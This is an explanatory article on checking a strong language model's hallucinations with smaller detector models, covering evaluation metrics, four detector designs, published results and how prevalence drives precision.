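# Judging a strong language model's hallucinations with a weaker detector

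## What does it mean to judge a strong model with a weaker one?

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their source material. A company whose model answers thousands of questions a day cannot have people read every answer, so developers often use a second model to check them, usually one much smaller and less capable in most respects. This raises the questions of how far to trust the second model's verdicts and what they show about the first model.

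*HHEM 2.1*, an announcement by Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, compares two of the company's checking models on a summary of a short encyclopedia passage about the film *Boyhood*. The passage covers the years of filming, the main character's childhood in Texas and his divorced parents, but it doesn't name a director or writer. The summary credits Richard Linklater as director, and Linklater and Vanessa Taylor as writers. Each model scores how well the passage supports the summary, from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). The older model returned 0.98 and the newer one 0.26, so at Vectara's cut-off of 0.5, only the newer model flagged the summary as unsupported.

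These models are small. HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of the newer one, has about 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Meta's general language model Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion, more than 3,000 times as many.

The generator is the model that writes the answer, and the detector is the model that checks it. The source is the document, or set of retrieved passages, that the answer should be based on. A claim is one checkable statement in an answer. The *Boyhood* summary contains several claims, and one bad claim makes the whole answer count as hallucinated.

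The passage supports neither claim about the film's credits, but only one of them is false. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but he wrote it alone, so the claim about Taylor is wrong. A statement is unfaithful if the source does not support it and unfactual if it is false in the world, and either fault can occur without the other. In an example from the model card for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, the source gives Berlin as the capital of France and the answer gives Paris. An answer of "Berlin" would be false but faithful to the source. HHEM-2.1-Open correctly gives the Paris answer a low faithfulness score, 0.011, even though the answer is true.

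*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document, and as hallucinated if it contradicts or misinterprets the document or if the document cannot verify it. The last condition includes a lot of harmless material. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add something the source does not contain but are often accurate. Support also runs in only one direction. "I visited Iowa" supports "I visited the United States", but not the reverse, because the second sentence doesn't say which state.

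Small detectors mostly check whether an answer is faithful to a source, because they lack the knowledge to judge it without one. Without a source, a detector would need to hold the relevant facts itself, and Vectara presumes in its *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025) that this would take a model at least as large as the generators under test. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) concede in *Luna* that their own 440-million-parameter detector is too small to hold the world knowledge that open-ended questions demand. A small detector can therefore expose a false statement only where the source covers the point correctly.

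### The four outcomes of a verdict

A detector's score becomes a verdict once someone sets a cut-off, and each verdict has one of four outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 answers, of which 100 are truly hallucinated.

| | Answer is hallucinated | Answer is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True positive, a catch (60) | False positive, a false alarm (40) |
| Detector leaves it unflagged | False negative, a miss (40) | True negative, a correct pass (860) |

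Recall is the share of truly hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly hallucinated. The detector flagged 100 answers and was right about 60 of them, so precision is also 60%, though the two figures often differ. Specificity is the share of sound answers that the detector leaves unflagged, here 860 of 900, or about 96%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, here about 78%.

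Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy can be high even for a useless detector. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 900 of these 1,000 answers, or 90%. Its recall would be zero and its specificity 100%, which average to a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Many researchers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but a high F1 can be misleading. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested several lightweight detectors on summaries, about half of them hallucinated. One detector, BERTScore, measures how closely a summary's wording matches that of its source. It had a recall of 99.1% and the highest F1 of the five methods on that task, but it was useless because it flagged nearly everything. Its precision of 49.2% was roughly the share of hallucinated summaries in the sample.

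Many papers treat the correct answer as the "positive" one. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of models that check other models' solutions to problems, the true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts, and a "false positive" is a wrong solution that it accepts. If hallucinated answers are the positives instead, that true positive rate becomes specificity, the true negative rate becomes recall, and the "false positive" becomes a miss. Si and colleagues also give the label 1 to faithful claims, while Faujdar and Kadvani give it to hallucinated ones. From here on, "positive" means hallucinated, and figures from papers with the opposite convention appear under their converted names.

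### Three senses of "weaker"

A detector can be weaker than a generator because it has fewer parameters, performs worse on most tasks, or was trained on a narrower range of material. These often coincide, but a detector can be weaker in one sense and stronger in another, and none of the three alone determines how well it detects hallucinations.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared detectors on four collections of human-labelled summaries. Several of the researchers work at Vectara, which makes HHEM-2.1-Open, though the results do not especially favour that detector. When each detector judged a whole summary at once, HHEM-2.1-Open averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy. GPT-4o, a large general model from OpenAI, did better, as expected, reaching up to 77.4% depending on the prompt. But Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with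 some seventy times as many parameters as HHEM-2.1-Open, averaged only about 58%, and TrueTeacher, a specialised detector with 11 billion parameters, averaged 62.5%. HHEM-2.1-Open lost its lead over Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers first split the summaries into separate claims, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 67.8% to its 67.1%.

The divergence is clearer with FaithLens, a detector that Si and colleagues built by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on judgements of faithfulness. They tested it on twelve tasks and measured its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated claims and the F1 for faithful ones.

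| Model | Kind | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | Specialised detector | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (size undisclosed) | General model | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | General model | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General model, the untrained base of FaithLens | 56.3 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. But it beats Llama-3.1-405B, a model fifty times its size, by more than ten points, and its own base model, which is the same size, by thirty. Specialised training evidently helped more here than size did. However, a large general model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote the explanations FaithLens trained on, so part of the small detector's skill came from a strong model.

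A detector's size may matter little, at least among small models. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) passed finished answers through seven open models, from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, and trained classifiers on the activity inside each model as it processed the text. The best and worst of the seven differed by only 2.3 percentage points in AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspect than a random sound one. A 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter version. Singh and colleagues conclude that detection quality levels off across this range. That may be right, but all seven systems also received Vectara's HHEM-2.1 score as an input, which would make their results somewhat more alike regardless of model size.

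Narrow training is the easiest weakness to overlook, because a narrowly trained detector can score highly on text like its training data. The detector in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) had an F1 of 0.915 on general text but 0.52 on biomedical claims. Belyi and colleagues found a similar gap with Luna. A version trained without financial questions, which involve reasoning over tables, had an AUC of 0.64 on them, compared with 0.82 for a version whose training included them.

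### Why developers use a weaker detector

The most obvious reason to use a weaker judge is money. Si and colleagues report that checking about 1,200 samples costs $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Belyi and colleagues report that Luna costs 97% less to run than checks built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and responds with 91% less delay. They work for Galileo, a company that sells evaluation tools.

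Delay matters most when the check must finish before the user sees the answer. According to Vectara, HHEM-2.1-Open needs under 600 megabytes of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to check some 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of text on an ordinary desktop processor. In the company's comparison, RAGAS, a checking framework that queries a large model, took up to 35 seconds with GPT-4 on a 4,096-token source, while the commercial HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Not every small detector is quick. The largest single model that Faujdar and Kadvani tried, with 184 million parameters, processed about 3.9 answers a second on a laptop, which suits an overnight audit better than a busy live service.

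Some of the most accurate detection methods also require access to the generator's internal activity while it writes, which a company that rents its generator through a commercial interface doesn't have. Singh and colleagues add that a system using several generators would need a separate implementation of such methods for each, and that running a very large generator a second time just for detection doubles the computing bill. A separate detector needs only the finished text and the source, so one detector can serve every generator a company uses, including future ones. It can also run on the company's own machines, which Belyi and colleagues consider a privacy advantage because customer data stays in-house.

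A small specialised detector can also make results repeatable, because anyone who keeps a copy of its weights can rerun the same test later and get the same scores. The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model that a developer prompts for a verdict, and if the model is hosted, its owner can change it at any time. When Vectara tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, the precision and recall of both were nearly swapped compared with figures other researchers had published for the same prompt. Vectara, which sells a competing product, suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime, but this is a guess. Hosted detectors can change too. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* identifies the detector behind the company's public leaderboard as HHEM-2.3, a commercial successor to the HHEM-2.1 that ranked models there before, and neither is the free HHEM-2.1-Open.

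These are all reasons of convenience, and they would matter little if a weaker model could not do the job. Vectara argues that detecting hallucinations is much easier than building a generator that never produces any. This is plausible for faithfulness, where the detector is given the evidence and only has to compare two texts, but the task may still be hard. Vectara also requires the detector's verdicts to correlate highly with those of human raters, and people have to measure whether a given detector meets that condition.

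### Flagging answers and estimating rates

Developers use a detector's verdicts in two different ways. One is to act on single answers, by blocking a flagged answer, sending it to a person or having the generator try again. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows how to do this for reasoning problems when a stronger check that uses more resources is also available. If the weaker check's scores are calibrated, so that eight in ten of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, the best policy has two cut-offs. The system accepts answers above the upper cut-off, rejects answers below the lower one, and uses the stronger check on the rest.

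The other use is to estimate how often a generator hallucinates. For its leaderboard, Vectara has each generator summarise the same set of articles, excludes refusals and reports the share of summaries that score below 0.5. This is the measured rate. The true rate is the share of summaries that are actually hallucinated, which can be observed directly only with human labels. Chundru and Biswas use their detector in the same way when they report that further training cut a small generator's measured hallucination rate from 85.5% to 37.7%.

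Filtering answers and estimating a hallucination rate tolerate different errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that in a system that regenerates every rejected answer until one passes, a false alarm only reduces throughput somewhat, whereas a miss goes straight to the user. A developer of such a system will accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses. A rate estimate, however, is accurate when the two kinds of error offset each other. The detector in the table of outcomes missed 40 hallucinated answers and raised 40 false alarms. It flagged 100 answers in 1,000, so its measured rate is 10%, exactly the true rate, although four in ten of its flags are wrong and four in ten hallucinated answers reach the user. A second detector that caught all 100 hallucinated answers but also flagged 90 of the 900 sound ones would be a far better filter, since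 it would stop every bad answer with only 90 needless regenerations. It would give a worse estimate, though, because its measured rate would be 19%, nearly double the true figure.

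## How does a small detector reach its verdict?

Most small detectors follow one of four designs. The first compares each claim in an answer with the source. The second labels the answer word by word. The third uses a small language model that writes out a verdict. The fourth passes the finished answer through a second model and classifies that model's internal activity.

To compare the designs, suppose a town posts this notice: "The Harlow Street library closed on 3 March for roof repairs. It will reopen in September. Until then, members can borrow books at the town hall." A generator summarises it as: "The Harlow Street library closed on 3 March so that builders could repair its roof. It will reopen in November. In the meantime, members can borrow books at the town hall." Only one word in the summary is wrong, the month of reopening.

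### Comparing claims with the source

The first design uses an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates three probabilities, which add up to one: that the first text supports the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. Many detectors split the answer into claims, compare each claim with the source and combine the scores. If the model checked the whole answer at once, a single wrong month in an otherwise accurate answer might barely change the result. The scores for the library summary might look like this.

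| Claim | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The library closed on 3 March for roof repairs | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| It will reopen in November | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Members can borrow books at the town hall | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The verdict now depends on how the detector combines the support scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, the summary passes if the detector uses the mean, which is 0.66, but is flagged if it uses the minimum, which is 0.08. The minimum is the better match if one bad claim makes an answer hallucinated. The mean also gets worse at catching a single bad claim as answers get longer. If the November claim sat among nine sound claims scoring 0.95 each, the mean would be 0.86. With the minimum, however, one sound claim that scores low by mistake is enough to flag the whole answer, so false alarms grow with the number of claims.

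Neither rule helps much if the entailment model scores the bad claim too high. "It will reopen in November" differs from the notice by one word, and if that similarity raised its support score to 0.55, the summary would pass under the minimum rule too.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a detector of this type that works in four steps.

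1. A general language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters lists up to ten claims from the answer. Its prompt tells it to copy them exactly, however implausible they are, because a model that quietly corrected a false statement would erase the error before anything had checked it.
2. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal parts. This gives up to 31 overlapping passages, ranging from the whole document to a sentence or so.
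3. DeBERTa-v3-large, an entailment model with 435 million parameters, compares every claim with every passage. A claim's score is the highest support probability from any passage minus the highest contradiction probability from any passage. The two can come from different passages.
4. The program combines the claim scores using their geometric mean (for three claims, the cube root of their product) and flags the answer if the result is 0.5 or lower. If any claim scores zero or below, the program sets the result to zero and flags the answer regardless of the other claims.

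If the table gives the highest probabilities across all passages, the three library claims score 0.96, −0.82 and 0.92, and the negative score determines the verdict.

Under the last rule, a single claim flags the whole answer if it is contradicted even slightly more than it is supported. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe such a claim as confidently contradicted, but the formula doesn't require confidence. In their worked example, which uses illustrative probabilities, the source describes a city's transit plan and the answer adds that the new stations will have underground parking. No passage supports the addition (0.06) or clearly contradicts it (0.21), but its score of −0.15 would be enough to flag the answer on its own. That verdict is right if unsupported material counts as hallucination.

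The strictness shows in HallDetect's results on a set of human-labelled news summaries. Its recall was 96% to 100%, depending on which language model split the summaries into claims, and its precision was 58% to 64%. When the same entailment model compared each whole article with its whole summary, recall was 52% and precision was 83%. Splitting the summaries probably explains part of the difference. However, as Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge, HallDetect also divides the source into passages, and they did not test the two changes separately. The rule for combining scores also changed.

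HallDetect's typical failure is a false alarm caused by missing context. When the program cuts a source into short passages, a pronoun can end up far from the name it refers to, and the entailment model may then find a contradiction that isn't there. The program takes the highest contradiction score from as many as 31 passages, so a mistake on any one of them can decide the verdict. On summaries of dialogue, where every method in the study did badly, almost four in five of HallDetect's flags were false alarms.

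#### Teaching an entailment model to check several facts

HallDetect uses an entailment model trained by other researchers. The developers of an earlier detector, *MiniCheck* (2024), created new training data for theirs. They argued that existing entailment datasets were too simple for checking language models, because one sentence of an answer can contain several facts, and each fact may depend on several sentences of the source. Human-labeled examples of real errors were also too scarce to train on.

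The developers began with claims that people had written. GPT-3.5 split each claim into separate facts, and for every fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination. For the fact "the library reopens after the school holidays", these might be "the library reopens in September" and "the school holidays end in August". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which gave one supported example. To make an unsupported example, the developers removed a sentence from one pair and had GPT-4 write a new document without it. They kept the result only if GPT-4 confirmed that the remaining information no longer supported the fact.

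A second procedure began with human-written documents. GPT-4 summarised each third of a document in one sentence. The developers then deleted sentences from that third, one at a time, and checked which facts in the summary were no longer supported.

In both procedures the same claim can appear with a document that supports it and with one that doesn't. A detector therefore can't do well by learning what false claims tend to sound like, and has to compare the claim with the document.

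The developers combined about 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The largest version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, reached 74.7% balanced accuracy across ten collections of human-labelled claims, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. An older entailment model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million examples, scored only 61.0%, so the kind of training data evidently mattered more than the amount of data or the size of the model.

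MiniCheck checks each sentence whole instead of splitting it into single facts. When its developers tried splitting sentences, GPT-4 gained 0.3 points, the rival detector AlignScore gained 1.1, and the largest MiniCheck lost 1.4, while splitting required two to four times as many checks. Tamber and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B judge improved by nearly ten points after splitting, but they split whole summaries, whereas the MiniCheck developers started from single sentences. Most of the benefit may come from breaking a long answer into sentences, with little more to gain from splitting those sentences, at least for a detector trained to check several facts at once.

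MiniCheck also assumes that a single document contains all the evidence for a sentence. It scores the sentence against each document and keeps the highest score, so a true sentence that draws on two documents can fail against both.

### Tagging the words of an answer

A tagger gives every token of the answer its own probability of being unsupported, so it doesn't need to split the answer into claims. In the library summary, a good tagger would mark only "November".

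vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a post from December 2025, presents a tagger called HaluGate. vLLM is open-source software for running language models, and HaluGate is part of a related program that directs users' requests to different models. A first classifier looks only at the user's request and judges whether the answer will need fact-checking, since there is no point in checking a poem for unsupported claims. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, 40% to 60% of requests skip the check at this stage.

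For the remaining requests, HaluGate joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence and passes it to ModernBERT, a text-processing model with about 150 million parameters. The source can be text that a tool returned to the generator. In vLLM's example, a database lookup returns that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the generator answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate scores each token of the answer, keeps those that score at least 0.8 and merges neighbouring ones into spans, which here are "1950" and "500 meters".

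An entailment model then compares each span with the source. HaluGate reports a serious error if the source contradicts the span, and an unverifiable statement if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If the source supports the span, HaluGate drops the flag. The operator chooses whether HaluGate blocks the answer, adds a warning to it, attaches the warning as hidden data for other software, or just logs the result. The whole check usually adds 76 milliseconds, and 162 in slow cases.

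The tagging step is the weak point. vLLM reports that the tagger alone has an F1 of 59%, that it misses nearly half of hallucinations, and that a third of its flags are wrong. These figures resemble those for *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025), the earlier tagger that inspired it. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model-written answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages. At finding the marked text, the larger version had a precision of 65% and a recall of 54%, though recall fell to 35% on summaries. It did much better at judging whole answers, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 78%, which is unsurprising because a tagger can catch a bad answer without finding every bad word in it.

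vLLM argues that the entailment step turns a mediocre detector into a useful one, because the tagger provides recall and the entailment model provides precision. The second half of this is plausible. But the entailment model examines only the spans that the tagger has already flagged, so it can't recover any of the hallucinations that the tagger missed. Whenever it wrongly clears a span, recall falls further. The post gives no accuracy figure for the two steps together.

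A tagger also has to handle sources that are too long to process at once. Luna, a tagger built by Belyi and colleagues, divides the source into windows and processes each one together with the question and the full answer. For each token of the answer, it keeps the highest support score from any window, and it scores the whole answer by its lowest-scoring token. In their example, an answer states that Washington, D.C., the capital of the US, was founded in 1791. One window of the source supports the part about the capital and another supports the date, but no window supports the whole sentence. Luna can find support for each part separately, whereas a detector that scored the whole answer against one window at a time would wrongly flag it.

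*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) criticizes taggers for judging each token in isolation, because hallucinations come in runs. In RAGTruth the median hallucinated span is five tokens long. After a hallucinated token, the next one is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a token that isn't hallucinated. Itkin computed 33 measurements for each token, including its overlap with the source, entailment scores and how improbable it was under a separate 1.1-billion-parameter model. A network that processed these measurements in sequence had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier that took one token at a time.

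The objection applies less to taggers like HaluGate and LettuceDetect, because their underlying model processes the whole sequence before it labels any token. At a cut-off of 0.5, Itkin's detector had a token-level F1 of only about 0.24, against 0.59 for HaluGate. Itkin's detector ranks tokens fairly well, but it would need a better cut-off before being used to flag them.

Tagging can check reasoning as well as compare answers with documents. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to mathematical and scientific reasoning, where a small tagger trained on synthetic labels outperformed much larger reasoning models.

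### Prompting or fine-tuning a small language model

The easiest detector to set up is a small LLM judge. The developer gives it a prompt containing the source, the question and the answer, and asks it whether the source supports the answer. The judge generates its verdict one token at a time, like any other text, sometimes after an explanation. For the library summary, a good judge might write that the notice gives September as the reopening date, and then return "hallucinated".

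Small models can be erratic judges. Oukelmoun and colleagues prompted several to reason step by step about the same news summaries they used to test HallDetect. Gemma-2-9B had an F1 of 0.59 and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.32. When the same models only split the claims for HallDetect and the entailment model judged them, F1 stayed between 0.73 and 0.77. The researchers suspect that compression made the judges less reliable, because they had reduced every language model to about four bits per parameter to fit a consumer graphics card. They didn't test uncompressed versions, so the models may be poor judges even without compression.

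A developer can fine-tune a small model for the task, but this takes many examples of hallucinated answers. In *Osiris*, Shan, Bauer and Manning (2025) produced theirs by altering correct answers. They started with MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four steps of reasoning across about twenty paragraphs. GPT-4o first checked that the original answers were correct and explained why. Using a different prompt, it then wrote plausible answers that the paragraphs did not support, again with an explanation.

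One question is who the band behind the song "Creeping Death" collaborated with. The band is Metallica, and the correct answer is the San Francisco Symphony. GPT-4o replaced it with the Berlin Philharmonic, which also appears in the source, but as a collaborator of the Scorpions. A detector that only checked whether the name appeared in the source would accept the wrong answer. To reject it, the detector has to connect the song to the band and the band to the orchestra.

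The dataset had 39,876 examples, 49.5% of them hallucinated. Shan and colleagues used it to fine-tune four models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They created hallucinated examples by keeping the source and changing the answer, whereas the MiniCheck developers mostly kept the claim and removed evidence from the source. Changing the answer seems closer to what a generator does when it hallucinates, but GPT-4o generated all the plausible mistakes in the dataset. If it tends to make certain kinds of substitution, the detector may learn those and do worse on others.

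The fine-tuned models are prone to false alarms, as training raised recall much more than precision. Shan and colleagues also report that the models do poorly on specialised industry questions, which their Wikipedia-based training data doesn't cover. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often failed to return a verdict in the required format, so GPT-4o mini had to correct their output. An entailment model or tagger avoids this problem because it returns numbers instead of text.

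FaithLens, the fine-tuned Llama model of Si and colleagues, belongs to this group too, and a larger model wrote the explanations for its training as well. The other designs also depend on larger models. GPT-4 generated and checked much of MiniCheck's training data, and GPT-4-turbo labelled Luna's by deciding which sentences of the source, if any, supported each sentence of an answer. A small detector therefore often approximates a larger model's judgement with less compute, and it may inherit some of that model's mistakes.

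### Using a second model's activations

The fourth design uses a language model without having it write anything. When the model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model also computes attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Researchers can pass a source and a finished answer through an open model, record these values and train a classifier to recognise the patterns that accompany hallucination.

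Singh and colleagues used this method on seven open models. They derived eighteen kinds of signal from each model's processing of an answer. The most useful signals measured attention, such as how much weight each part of the model placed on the source while processing the answer. In the library example, the classifier would look for a change in attention around "November". Other signals measured the strength of activations in each layer or how early the model settled on a prediction, and a few, such as word overlap with the source, did not use activations.

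The researchers collected 72,135 labelled examples from five datasets and held back 30% for validation and testing. They used AUC to measure how well the classifiers ranked hallucinated answers above sound ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The measure does not depend on the cut-off a developer later chooses.

On RAGTruth, the best AUC for each of the seven models fell between 0.814 and 0.837, although the largest model was eighteen times the size of the smallest. These classifiers were trained only on RAGTruth's own 10,563 training examples. Classifiers trained on all five datasets, a larger and more varied mixture, did slightly worse on the same test, at 0.798 to 0.816. The choice of training data therefore made about as much difference as the choice of model.

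Despite that advantage, Singh and colleagues' detectors reached only 67% to 70% balanced accuracy on the collections used to test MiniCheck, which they had kept out of training, while MiniCheck reached 75%. They blame the length of the sources, which averaged about 3,000 characters in the new test, because they had cut the training sources to 1,200. For six to nine of the signals, including word overlap, values associated with hallucination in the original data were associated with sound answers in the new test. The researchers expect training on longer sources to close most of the gap, but they had not yet done this.

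They also report that the method works equally well on text from six generators, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama-2. This would matter to a company that wants one detector for several generators, but the evidence is weak. Their processed data did not record which generator wrote each answer, so they used what they call "synthetic groupings" of 377 answers each. We can learn little about how the method performs on different generators by comparing these groups.

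In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler version. They passed a source and a continuation through an "observer" model, whose parameters they left unchanged, and took the activations from one layer at the final full stop. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the total to a probability of hallucination. If a probe this simple works, the observer model must already represent something close to the difference between supported and unsupported text.

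On news summaries, the probe had an F1 of 0.98 with Gemma-2-9B as the observer, and it still reached 0.78 with the much older and smaller GPT-2-small. The researchers also built ContraTales, a set of short stories whose endings may contradict an earlier fact, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. On these stories, the probe scored only 0.70 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version. Across the Gemma models, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off from the middle onwards.

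Size therefore seems to matter more here than it did for Singh and colleagues. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters, so they might have missed an improvement beyond that point. The type of error probably matters too. The wording of "he went for a haircut" isn't suspicious, so the observer has to work out that a bald man wouldn't need one. Further training also helped. In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues first trained Gemma-2-9B further on 1,000 correct story endings, with no hallucinated ones, and the probe's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

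The news results are probably too optimistic. GPT-4.1 models wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated sentences, and were told to invent a detail in the hallucinated ones. O'Neill and colleagues warn that such text may contain patterns that natural hallucinations lack. Singh and colleagues' detectors were also nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.99, on a dataset whose errors they describe as swapped names and other entities.

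It is also unclear what the probe detects. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million unrelated passages, the ones it scored as least hallucinated were full of repeated phrases. They then altered a small generator's activations along the direction the probe had learned. Pushing towards "hallucinated" raised the share of hallucinated summaries to 86%, as judged by GPT-4.1. Pushing the other way lowered it to 35%, but raised the repetition rate to 84%. The researchers take this as evidence that the direction controls hallucination. But the direction may partly track whether text repeats what came before, which usually, but not always, goes along with being faithful. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the probe scored 0.75 on ContraTales, while a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.66. To the extent that the probe does rely on repetition, though, it would catch "November",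 which appears nowhere in the library's notice, more easily than the Berlin Philharmonic, which the source mentions by name.

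## Why can precision and recall differ so much?

Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually hallucinated. Because the flagged answers include false alarms on sound answers, precision depends on how many sound answers the detector checks as well as on how good it is. The same detector can therefore have high precision on one generator's answers and low precision on another's.

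### The precision formula

Let t be the true rate, r the detector's recall and s its specificity. A share t of all answers are hallucinated, and the detector flags a fraction r of those, which makes rt. The remaining 1 − t are sound, and it wrongly flags a fraction 1 − s of those, which makes (1 − s)(1 − t). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = rt / (rt + (1 − s)(1 − t))

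The denominator is also the measured rate. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, each with 1,000 answers and a specificity of 95%.

| Case | Hallucinated answers | Recall | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary generator | 100 | 60% | 60 | 45 | 57% | 10.5% |
| B: better generator | 20 | 60% | 12 | 49 | 20% | 6.1% |
| C: better generator, subtler errors | 20 | 30% | 6 | 49 | 11% | 5.5% |

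Cases A and B differ only in the generator. The generator in B hallucinates a fifth as often, so the detector has a fifth as many errors to catch and slightly more answers without hallucinations to flag by mistake, and so precision falls from 57% to 20%. Case C adds the possibility that a stronger generator's remaining errors are also harder to detect, which later evidence supports.

A detector can miss most hallucinations and still overstate the hallucination rate. In case C, the detector misses 14 of the 20 hallucinations but raises 49 false alarms, so the measured rate is nearly three times the true rate of 2%. A detector understates the rate only when its misses outnumber its false alarms. With this detector, even a generator that never hallucinated would have a measured rate of 5%.

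Real improvements also look smaller in the measured rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that if recall (r) and specificity (s) are the same for two generators, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by r + s − 1, called Youden's J. In cases A and B, J is 0.55, so a true improvement of 8 percentage points appears as 4.4. The measured rate is distorted further in case C, where it is lower than in case B although the generator hallucinates just as often.

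Real detectors show the same drop in precision. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to find statements in peer reviews that the reviewed paper does not support. Its precision was 87% on a test set in which about half the reviews contained errors inserted by a language model. They then ran it on 1,161 real reviews written by people, 20 of which contained hallucinations according to two experts. The detector found all 20 but also flagged 252 reviews without hallucinations, so its precision was about 7%. Its specificity fell from roughly 87% on the test set to 78% on the real reviews, but this explains little of the drop in precision. Even with the test set's recall and specificity, the formula gives a precision of only about 10% when 1.7% of reviews contain hallucinations.

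Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger general model, found 17 of the 20 hallucinations with three false alarms, for a precision of 85%. When hallucinations are this rare, precision depends far more on specificity than on recall.

Even a detector with very high specificity may have low precision when hallucinations are rare. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used GPT-4.1-mini to check claims about heart disease written by GPT-5.4, a more capable model. They audited all 606 claims that the detector flagged on its first pass and found that 284, or 47%, were hallucinated. From a doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims, they also estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. These figures imply that the detector flagged only about 2% of sound claims.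 More than half its flags were still wrong because sound claims outnumbered hallucinated ones by roughly twenty to one. Recall was also low, with a single run catching only 36% to 41% of the distinct errors that the audit confirmed.

Long before language models, people made the mistake of judging a positive result without asking how common the condition is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces this mistake to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on the base-rate fallacy.

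### Moving the cut-off

Most detectors return a hallucination score, so a developer can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the cut-off for flagging. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the model's recall averaged 83% across six datasets, but it flagged 17% of sound answers. At a cut-off where it flagged only 1% of sound answers, recall fell to 35%. The table applies these averages to the two true rates from the invented cases, 10% and 2%.

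| Sound answers flagged | Recall | Precision at a true rate of 10% | Measured rate | Precision at a true rate of 2% | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 82.9% | 35% | 23.9% | 9% | 18.6% |
| 5% | 60.5% | 57% | 10.6% | 20% | 6.1% |
| 3% | 53.0% | 66% | 8.0% | 27% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 35.4% | 80% | 4.4% | 42% | 1.7% |

For the generator that hallucinates 10% of the time, the cut-off that flags 5% of sound answers gives a measured rate close to the true one. For the better generator, the same cut-off gives a measured rate three times the true one, while the 1% cut-off comes close. But at that cut-off the detector would miss 13 of every 20 hallucinated answers. A developer also needs some idea of the true rate to pick the right cut-off.

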